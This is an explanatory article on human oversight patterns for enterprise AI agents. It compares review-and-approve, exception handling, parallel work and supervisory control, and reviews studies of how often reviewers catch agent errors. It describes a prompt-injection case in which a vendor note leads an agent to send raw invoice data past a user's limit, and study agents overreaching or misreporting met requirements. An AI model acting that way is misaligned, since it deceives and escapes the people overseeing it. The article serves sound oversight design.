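# Human-in-the-loop patterns for enterprise AI agents: review-and-approve, exception handling, parallel work and supervisory control compared

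## The four patterns and the terms used to compare them

An enterprise AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that uses tools such as email, databases or a command line to carry out a multi-step task for an organisation. Unlike a simple chatbot, it can send a payment, change a customer's record or delete a file. An action is any step that reads or changes something outside the agent.

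"Human in the loop" usually means any arrangement in which a person takes part in an AI agent's work, and it covers at least four patterns. In review-and-approve, the agent prepares an action or a piece of work, which takes effect only after a person approves it. In exception handling, the agent completes ordinary cases alone and passes selected cases to a person. In parallel work, people and agents work at the same time. They may do different parts of a job or work separately on the same case, or a person may review while the agent continues. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits for one or more running agents, watches them and steps in when needed.

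The design of the system determines which of these patterns an organisation gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's makers designed it to operate without its user, and distinguishes this from capability. An agent that must consult someone before every action has little autonomy, however capable it is. Even a weak agent can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task.

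Adding a person does not by itself make the work safe. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that the overseer is often also the user, with their own task to finish. The stage at which the person reviews the work also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. For example, a finance manager who approves the plan "pay every invoice that matches a purchase order" may have no way of seeing that the agent will enter a wrong account number on one of them.

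Many companies limit how much their agents do without human involvement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 68% of the deployed agents in its survey ran fewer than ten steps before they needed a person, and 47% ran fewer than five. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports that four of the companies interviewed gave agents bounded jobs, such as code review and log analysis, and checked the results through human review, tests or other means. Some software teams give agents much more independence. Microsoft, in an article that draws on its 2026 Work Trend Index, describes developers who hand over whole tasks and judge only the finished product, and it reports that autonomous agents write nearly all of the internal code at Anthropic.

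### One job under each pattern

Suppose a company's agent processes 1,000 supplier invoices a day. It compares each invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, then prepares or makes the payment. It gets 2% wrong, or 20 a day, with errors such as duplicate payments, misread amounts and payments to the wrong supplier's account. Each uncaught error costs $400 on average, so without any checking the company loses $8,000 a day. A clerk takes three minutes to review an invoice, which costs $2. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

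Under review-and-approve, the agent fills in each payment and stops at an approval step, where a clerk compares the invoice with the proposed payment and approves it, corrects it or sends it back. No money moves before this review. A thousand three-minute reviews take 50 hours, so the company needs six or seven people who do little else.

With exception handling, the agent pays most invoices itself and passes the rest to a clerk, a step known as escalation. It escalates an invoice when a rule written in advance requires it or when the agent is unsure about the case. The reason might be an amount above a ceiling, a supplier with new bank details, or a delivery that does not match the order. If the agent escalates 100 invoices, the clerk needs five hours to review them. Nobody reviews the other 900, which may contain errors.

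In parallel work, the clerks and the agent work at the same time. The agent might match and pay invoices while a clerk discusses disputed deliveries with suppliers. In other versions, the clerk separately processes the same invoice as the agent, or checks finished invoices while the agent processes others.

In supervisory control, one person might oversee five agents, each handling 200 invoices. The supervisor decides which suppliers the agents may pay and sets each agent's daily spending limit, then watches totals and warnings and sees very few individual invoices. If an agent starts paying the same supplier every few minutes, the supervisor pauses it.

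### Four questions that separate them

| Pattern | What brings the person in? | What share of cases does the person see? | Does the action wait? | What happens if the person does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review-and-approve | Every case the agent prepares | All | Yes | No invoice gets paid |
| Exception handling | A rule, or the agent's own doubt | A selected part | Only for escalated cases | Ordinary invoices go out; escalated ones sit in a queue |
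| Parallel work | The person's own share of the job | Anything from a part to all | Usually not, unless the job needs both results | The agent's share goes ahead; the person's share stays undone |
| Supervisory control | A warning, or the supervisor's decision to look | Few; mostly totals and patterns | No | Every agent carries on within its limits |

The last question is the most useful for distinguishing arrangements that look alike on a screen. Baum and Laux (2026) base their classification in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* on almost the same point. They find the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" "vexingly ambiguous" and look at the person's causal role instead. The person is a gate if the process cannot produce a result without them, and a switch if the process runs by itself but they can stop or change it. Someone whose signature is mandatory is still a gate, even if signing has become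 routine.

Suppose the company sends all its payments in one run at midnight. In one version, a clerk must release the run. In another, the clerk can remove invoices during the evening, but the run goes ahead regardless. The clerk looks at the same list and presses much the same buttons in both versions. If the clerk is ill one day, the company pays its suppliers late in the first version and pays all 20 wrong invoices in the second.

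Approval software can blur the difference because requests expire. Microsoft's training material for developers describes approval requests with timeout policies, and somebody has to decide whether an expired request counts as refusal or consent. The approval step is still a gate if it counts as refusal, but if it counts as consent, the company has a veto with a deadline, even if the software calls it approval. Asking after the agent has already done something irreversible is weaker than either, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes it as "notification rather than control".

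One process can combine several of these arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Exception handling is also mixed. The clerk is a gate for the 100 escalated invoices but plays no part in the other 900 unless the company adds another check.

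### When a review pays

Comparing the patterns on cost requires three more terms. The error rate is the share of cases the agent gets wrong before anyone checks them, here 2%. The catch rate is the share of wrong cases sent to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Delay is the time between when the agent is ready to act and when the action takes effect.

Consider a single invoice. The chance that it is wrong equals the error rate, and the chance that the reviewer then stops it equals the catch rate. Each stopped error saves the company the loss it would have caused. Multiplying the three gives the average saving from one review, and the review pays when that saving is larger than its cost:

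error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of review

For the invoices, the expected saving is 0.02 × catch rate × $400, or $8 × catch rate. This exceeds the $2 spent only when the clerk stops more than 25% of the wrong invoices. A clerk who stops half of them saves $4 for every $2 spent.

The share of errors the clerk must catch to justify review rises as the agent improves. At an error rate of 1%, the clerk must catch more than half of the errors. At 0.5%, even a perfect reviewer only breaks even, although five wrong invoices would still go out every day without review. The required share falls where errors cluster. If the company can identify a group of invoices in which one in ten is wrong, catching just over 5% of the errors is enough to justify reviewing that group, which is the reasoning behind exception handling.

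The test leaves out the cost of correcting a stopped error and the possibility that clerks will hold up correct invoices. It also leaves out delay, though a company can add that to the cost side. If waiting costs $1 per invoice in missed early-payment discounts, the required catch rate rises from 25% to 37.5%. The $400 figure is an average, so a firm that could not survive a single $200,000 mistake has reason to review its largest payments even when review fails the test.

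### Levels of automation

The idea that machines can have more or less independence is much older than AI agents. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sheridan and Verplank studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles. No machine of the time could do such work alone, so in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) they proposed intermediate levels of automation, along with supervisory control, in which people assign tasks to machines and then monitor them.

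The condensed version of the scale that later authors quote has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The levels most relevant to agents are in the middle. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards. Baum and Laux place their break between levels 5 and 6, where the computer no longer needs the person's approval and the person can only veto, although this is just one more step on the scale.

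Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They distinguished four kinds of work that a machine can take over (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can be automated to a different level. For example, the invoice agent could read and match every document without help but leave the decision to pay with a clerk.

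Neither scale corresponds directly to the four patterns. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out that the title of the table in the 1978 report limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. An agent takes many such steps in a day, and they can fall at different levels. In exception handling, for example, the invoices that the agent escalates are at level 5 and the rest are at level 7 or higher. Johnson and colleagues add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough, so calling an agent "autonomous" means little without naming the task.

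### Competing vocabularies

No standard list of patterns exists. Mitchell and colleagues trace the term "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the act; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions for the person: in, on and over the loop. The software company Red Hat has ten, including "behind" and "around". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists approval before execution, review after execution and escalation triggers. A European standard that would supply common terminology was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The version from Germany's standards institute, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October.

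Microsoft's list comes from the recent history of programming. An author writes the code while the AI suggests the next line. An editor receives a full draft and decides what to keep. A director hands over a whole task with a specification and guardrails, then evaluates the result. An orchestrator runs several agents at once on a shared task list, and the agents return exceptions for review.

| Common label | Nearest of the four patterns |
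|---|---|
| Approval gate | Review-and-approve |
| Escalation trigger | Exception handling |
| Human on the loop | Supervisory control, often with exception handling |
| Author | None: the person does the work and the AI assists |
| Editor | Review-and-approve, one draft at a time |
| Director | Supervisory control of one agent, with review-and-approve at the end |
| Orchestrator | Supervisory control of several agents, with exception handling |

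These matches are approximate, and some labels mislead. Feng and colleagues name five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. As *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarizes the scale, the agent turns to an approver only in specified risky situations. That makes the role a form of exception handling, although its name suggests someone who signs off every action. Sources also define "over the loop" differently. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* it means setting objectives and reviewing overall performance, while Red Hat reserves it for oversight with an explicit veto.

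"Parallel" needs the most care because it has three current meanings. Feng and colleagues apply it to a user and an agent each doing their own part of a job. It can also describe review that runs alongside the agent's work, as in Microsoft's developer material, where people approve or reject requests without blocking the agent. In its account of the orchestrator, Microsoft uses the word for many agents running at once under one person. Only the first two are parallel work in the sense defined above. The orchestrator belongs under supervisory control because the person directs the agents and has no invoices or code of their own to work through.

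## Review and approve: how an approval step works and where to put it

Most toolkits for building agents now include an approval step, which a developer can often switch on with one line of code. When an agent acts, its language model writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to give it (the arguments), and ordinary software then runs the tool. An approval step holds the call until someone answers.

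### One approval from start to finish

Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay a supplier $4,180. Its model writes a call to the payment tool, with the supplier, account number and amount as arguments. Before the tool runs, software outside the model checks the call against the company's rules. A rule can cover every use of a tool or depend on the arguments. LangChain, which makes toolkits for agent developers, lets them write a short test for each call, so that payments above $1,000 wait for approval and smaller ones go through. Anthropic's toolkit checks prohibitions first, then rules that require a person's confirmation. Both kinds of rule apply even when the developer has turned on a mode that skips permission prompts.

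If the payment needs approval, the software saves the agent's state, which is everything needed to continue from the same point, and stops. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends storing this state when a review might take time and resuming the same run later. No server has to keep running in the meantime. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* says the wait can last for months.

The request then has to reach someone, and the toolkits leave most of the routing to the company. In Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the program that started the agent must collect the answer and pass it back. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims adds the request to a list of pending approvals, sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. The recipient also needs the right authority, because an approval step can otherwise give people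 powers the company never granted them. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) gives the example of a support worker who approves a $5,000 refund that they could not have issued by hand.

The clerk can now approve, edit or reject the payment. An edit changes the arguments before the tool runs, for instance to correct the account number. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a large change can lead the model to reconsider its approach and call the tool again. After a rejection, the tool does not run and the agent receives the refusal, preferably with a reason. With a reason such as "Amount exceeds order total", the agent has something to correct; without one, it may make the same call again. Once the clerk has decided, the software loads the saved state and the agent carries on.

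### What can go wrong along the way

The clerk may see a description that does not match the payment. The model's own explanation is a poor check on the payment because the same model chose the action, and an attacker who has planted instructions in a supplier's document can influence both the explanation and the action. Holloran recommends showing the real arguments next to the effect as calculated by the company's own code. A reviewer will notice "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" at once but could easily miss the same mistake behind "I'm processing the customer's refund". Developers can also get this wrong without any attacker. In Microsoft's tutorial, the approval request contains the function's name and arguments, but one of the two code samples prints only the name.

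An approval can also cover more than the clerk saw. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an option to approve a tool for the rest of a run. A clerk who chooses it for a $40 payment has approved every later payment in that run, whatever the amount, and the approval still applies after the run pauses and resumes. Anthropic offers "approve and remember", which stores a rule so that later matching calls skip the prompt. If the rule is broad, it can let through many calls that nobody has reviewed.

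Reviewing calls in batches carries a similar risk. By default, LangChain's software gathers all the calls the agent proposes in one turn and matches the reviewer's decisions to them by position. If the decisions come back in the wrong order, the software can approve the wrong payment. A newer mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, matches decisions by identifier instead.

While the request waits, the facts behind it can change. Another clerk may have paid the invoice by hand, or the purchasing department may have cancelled the order. LangChain therefore advises developers to read prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause, before the tool changes anything. The approver's permissions can change too, so Holloran would check them again when the action runs. The agent's program may also have changed. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the saved state and keeping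 the old version available for requests that began under it.

The developer's test for whether a call needs approval can cause a worse failure. LangChain's software runs this test again when the agent resumes, and if the call no longer needs approval, the tool runs regardless of the reviewer's answer. Suppose the test holds back payments above a supplier's usual maximum and looks up that maximum in a live database. If someone raises the maximum during the wait, the payment goes out even though the clerk rejected it. A test that uses only the call's own arguments and a fixed threshold avoids the problem.

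Resuming can also repeat work. When LangGraph, LangChain's toolkit for multi-step agents, resumes, it reruns the whole block of code that contained the pause instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If that block created an accounting record before asking for approval, rerunning it creates a second one. Developers can put such actions after the pause or make them idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Holloran suggests tagging each payment with the identifier of its tool call and refusing to run the same identifier twice. This also prevents duplicate payments when someone double-clicks, or when the software crashes after sending the money but before recording the payment.

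If nobody responds to an approval request, LangGraph waits indefinitely, so a forgotten request can leave a supplier unpaid without any alarm. A timeout ends the wait, but the developer has to decide what happens next, as in the midnight payment run. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that the system "fail closed", or block the action, if the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable. Cloudflare's expense sample waits seven days, then reports that it is escalating to a manager and stops with an error, so the developer has to write the escalation itself.

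### Approving an action, a plan or finished work

An approval step can hold back one tool call, a plan for the whole job or a completed result. This choice determines which mistakes the reviewer can see.

Approving actions one at a time is the most precise form of approval, because the reviewer sees the exact call that will run, but it is also the most tiring. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary study in which eight people supervised commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. One participant said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

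A plan is much quicker to review, and the reviewer sees it before the agent has spent time on the wrong job. Anthropic's toolkit has a plan mode in which the agent explores the material and asks questions before it proposes changes. Reviewing a plan can catch misunderstandings about the goal, which Zhou and colleagues consider a common source of early errors. It does not reveal faults in execution, such as the wrong account number in the finance manager's case. The most frequent error in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study was a mismatch between the agent's activity list and what the agent did. In one case the list recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th selected.

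A reviewer who checks finished work can judge it as a whole, including whether its parts fit together. The check only counts as approval if the work has not yet taken effect, as with a draft contract or an unreleased payment run. But the reviewer finds mistakes late, after the agent has built other steps on them. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

A company can combine the three on one job. The invoice team could approve the matching rules in the morning, let the agent prepare the day's payments as drafts, and review them before release. Payments to new bank accounts could still wait for individual approval.

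### Sorting actions by reversibility and consequence

If every call needs approval, reviewers stop reading, a problem measured in the next section. Holloran therefore sorts actions into three tiers by how much damage a mistake would do. The invoice agent examples are illustrative.

| Tier | Example from the invoice agent | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible and cheap | Reading an order, labelling an invoice, drafting an email | No approval; keep a log |
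| Reversible but visible to others | Updating a supplier's support ticket | Approval only above a threshold, such as a bulk change |
| Irreversible or external | Sending money, deleting records | Approval every time, with the calculated effect on screen |

The tiers combine whether an action can be undone with how much harm a mistake would do, and these do not always go together. Holloran puts an email to the user who asked for it in the middle tier. Nobody can unsend the email, but the risk is tolerable because a mistake would do little harm. By contrast, a company can undo an agent's decision to suspend its largest supplier's account, but by then it may have missed a delivery. Asking separately whether an action can be undone and how much harm it could do in the meantime catches both cases.

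Whether an action is reversible also depends partly on how the system is designed. A payment sent immediately belongs in the top tier, but one queued for a midnight run can be reversed until then. Similarly, deleted files can be restored for 30 days if the system moves them to a holding folder for that long. Changes like these can remove the need for many approvals, and so can taking tools away from the agent. Holloran argues that if every tool lands in the top tier, the agent probably has more access than its job requires.

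The approval rules belong in code that runs after the model chooses an action. An instruction such as "always ask before paying a new supplier" depends on the model following it, and a malicious document could cause the model to ignore it.

### When harmless steps add up

Sorting actions one at a time misses damage that builds up over several of them. If payments above $1,000 go to a clerk, ten payments of $900 to the same supplier pass without review. A rule on the daily total is a simple remedy for that case. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder one.

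In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to match up a company's supplier invoices and allows it to give an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user did not allow the agent to share. To notice this, the reviewer would have to connect the request with a much earlier step in the job and with the user's original instruction.

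Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen that makes this connection. Separate software records what the agent does and which files it makes from which. Each new file inherits the history of everything that went into it, even though the agent may have copied only part of the contents. The approval screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and their combined effect, here that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, with links to the recorded steps. If the record is incomplete, the software reports the effect as unknown instead of safe.

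In a test with 80 volunteers, reviewers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a plain prompt and 24.2% with this screen. Adding the exact arguments to the plain prompt lowered the rate to 43.3%, and also adding the user's restriction and a complete log in time order lowered it to 32.5%. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance. The screen also depends on the tracking software, which detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the summary has little protection against the violations the software misses.

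### How often to check a long job

An agent can redo a draft, an image edit or a shopping cart without lasting harm. Mistakes in such work mostly waste time, and they waste more of it on longer jobs because errors compound. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

Zhou and colleagues ask where a person should check such a job to lose the least time. In their preliminary study, most people followed the same routine. They compared the result with what they had asked for (confirm). If it was wrong, they went back through the steps to find the first bad one (diagnose) and told the agent how to fix it (correct). The agent then repeated everything from that step on (redo).

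Frequent checks cost more time in confirmation. Rare checks cost more in diagnosis and redoing, because there are more steps to search and more work to throw away. The model finds the cheapest balance. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will check next after step j. The expected time from there to a correct finish has three parts:

- the time to confirm the work at step j;
- if every step since i is right, the expected time for the rest of the job after j;
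- if step m was the first to go wrong, the time to inspect each step from i + 1 to m, correct m, redo m to j, and finish the job from the last good step, m − 1.

The second and third parts count in proportion to their probability. In symbols, with the same times for every step:

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × D + K + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j. C is the time for one confirmation, D for inspecting one step, K for explaining a correction and R for redoing one step. P is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all right, and F(m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one. V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over the possible next checks, and is zero once the user has verified the last step. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under every schedule.

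#### A five-step example

The paper's example has five steps with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, so all five succeed only 32% of the time. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time K because it does not change where the checks should go.

The calculation works backwards from the last step. If only step 5 remains unverified, the user must check after it, which adds 1 to the total. The step is wrong with probability 0.15, in which case the user inspects it, the agent redoes it and the user must check again. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives about 1.53. The same method gives V(3) ≈ 2.39 and V(2) ≈ 3.22, in both cases with a single check after step 5. When the user has verified only step 1, the best next check is after step 3, and V(1) ≈ 5.48.

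At the start of the job, the best first check comes after step 2:

V(0) = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (1 + 2 + V(0)) + 0.21 × (2 + 1 + 5.48) ≈ 7.5

The 1 is the confirmation. Both steps are right with probability 0.49, which leaves the user with 3.22 units to go. Step 1 is wrong with probability 0.30. The user then inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and the job is back at the start. Step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong with probability 0.21. The user then inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and the job restarts with step 1 verified.

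If nothing goes wrong, the user checks twice, after steps 2 and 5. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable, with a 51% chance that at least one has failed. Checking after every step would take about 9.0 units, and checking only at the end about 9.7. Having an early check matters more than its exact position, since moving it to step 1 or step 3 raises the total only to 7.7 or 7.9.

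#### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing images (12 steps) and playing the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). Each person did every kind of task under both schedules. The content differed between the two, but the error was in the same position. Each person also did one task without an error.

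The scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. They would therefore help little with an agent that usually fails near the end of its jobs.

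The size of the saving also reflects how unreliable the simulated agent was. Its steps succeeded between 87.5% and 93% of the time, so it would complete only about a third of its tasks without an error. The researchers derived these rates from their own early runs of agents, and today's agents do much better. The model places fewer checks when agents are more reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, it places a check after nearly every step when steps succeed 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when they succeed 99% of the time.

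That last result would be dangerous to apply to payments, because in the model only time matters and the agent can redo any step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should require checks before high-stakes actions, no matter how reliable the agent is. For the invoice agent, the schedule could apply to preparing drafts, while releasing money would still need separate approval.

The model also requires a clear difference between right and wrong, which real work does not always have. In the preliminary study, an agent booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants could not decide whether to call that an error. More seriously, the model assumes that people find the errors they look for. In 5 of the 40 preliminary trials, participants missed an error. Once a check has passed, the model treats every earlier step as correct, so an error the user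 overlooks stays in the work and later searches start after it.

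## Review and approve: how often people catch an agent's mistakes

An approval step is worth its cost only if the reviewer stops enough mistakes. In the invoice example, the clerk has to stop more than 25% of the wrong payments. In several 2026 experiments, the overall rates at which people caught an agent's mistakes ranged from about 14% to about 60%.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

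Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask developers for permission before it runs a command on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people respond to these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

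Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands. An automated reviewer is a separate model or program that checks an agent's actions and allows, blocks or escalates them. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so together the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, and missed 110.

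About 17% of testers caught a dangerous command when it came early in a session, and about 5% did when it came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. How well the figure applies to ordinary work is much less certain, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the result to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

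Players of an online game about approving agent commands missed a third of the threats over 40,000 plays, compared with about six in seven missed by Anthropic's testers, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The game was not a controlled study, and its players had reason to expect threats.

### Approval fatigue

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone does not prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

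Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A rejection does not always mean the user caught an error, since they may prefer another approach, but it shows that people are willing to say no. A likely explanation comes from separate Anthropic research on Claude Code sessions, which found that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A plan therefore concerns something they have opinions about, while a permission prompt usually concerns a detail they have already left to Claude.

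Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they are repeatedly asked for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity described it as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned on a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

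*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

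Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In the second system, routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs to catch a dangerous one, though most people would call that system safer.

Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of when it is safer to ask a person to approve fewer commands. Suppose a dangerous command comes up late in a long session. If the agent has asked about everything, the person has about a 5% chance of catching it. If a rule has kept the number of prompts low and sends this command to the person, the chance is about 17%. Using the rule is therefore safer if it picks out the dangerous command more than about 29% of the time (5 ÷ 17). This assumes that the drop from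 17% to 5% is due entirely to the number of prompts, which the experiment did not establish.

### Asking less often, or asking for rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested alternatives to asking the user about every action. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions on the day before a trip. Eleven actions were needed for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

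One group decided on all 18 actions. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and escalated the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set standing rules for whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never act, for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Asked about escalated actions | Wrote rules first |
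|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an action beyond the request | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all such actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In the second group, the model blocked nothing and escalated the same ten actions to every participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. This group was therefore not a test of automated review. Its participants decided on the same seven actions as the first group, with fewer routine prompts in between.

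Asking less often did not help here. The second group approved slightly more of the seven actions, although Yan did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. The result does not rule out approval fatigue, because 18 quick decisions may be too few to tire anyone.

People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided on every action, after adjustment for the actions and their order (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two thirds of the actions beyond the request. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under a permissive rule. Every private-information action in the script went beyond the request, so a "never" rule would not have blocked anything these participants had asked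 for. Even so, 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for private information, and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages.

Yan's study does not show why the rule-writers approved so much. Their approval rate was higher partly because the strictest participants had already blocked some actions with "never" and did not see those prompts. That does not explain why the group blocked less overall, since the total includes everything the rules stopped. Recruitment does not seem to explain it either. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then added more to the rule-writing group alone, but the gap was still 25 points among the original participants.

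Not every action that people approved in this study was a mistake. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The study also used imaginary money and messages.

Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, for example to allow messages to one recipient. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. In that case, the new rule would permanently allow actions that people had approved only because they were tired.

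### Finding errors in finished work

People answer a permission prompt in seconds, but they have more time and more evidence when they review finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that does tasks on the web.

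One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

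For the third study, the researchers added the checklist and assumptions to the agent's full record, with links to the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two answers out of 48.

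Judging by the averages in the paper, the new display did not help people catch more errors, as participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from people wrongly rejecting fewer good answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display than with the old one, at 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale. One likely reason is that the checklist followed the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

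Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied silent errors, which leave the work looking finished and correct. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and passed the supplied tests but contained a silent error in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

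Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). For 34 of the 43 errors they missed (79%), they had rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the work is right.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the supplied tests, but often the extra check could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it totalled a customer's charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the total should be zero, but asking the agent to "check" its work or rerunning the supplied example might not. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the error, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

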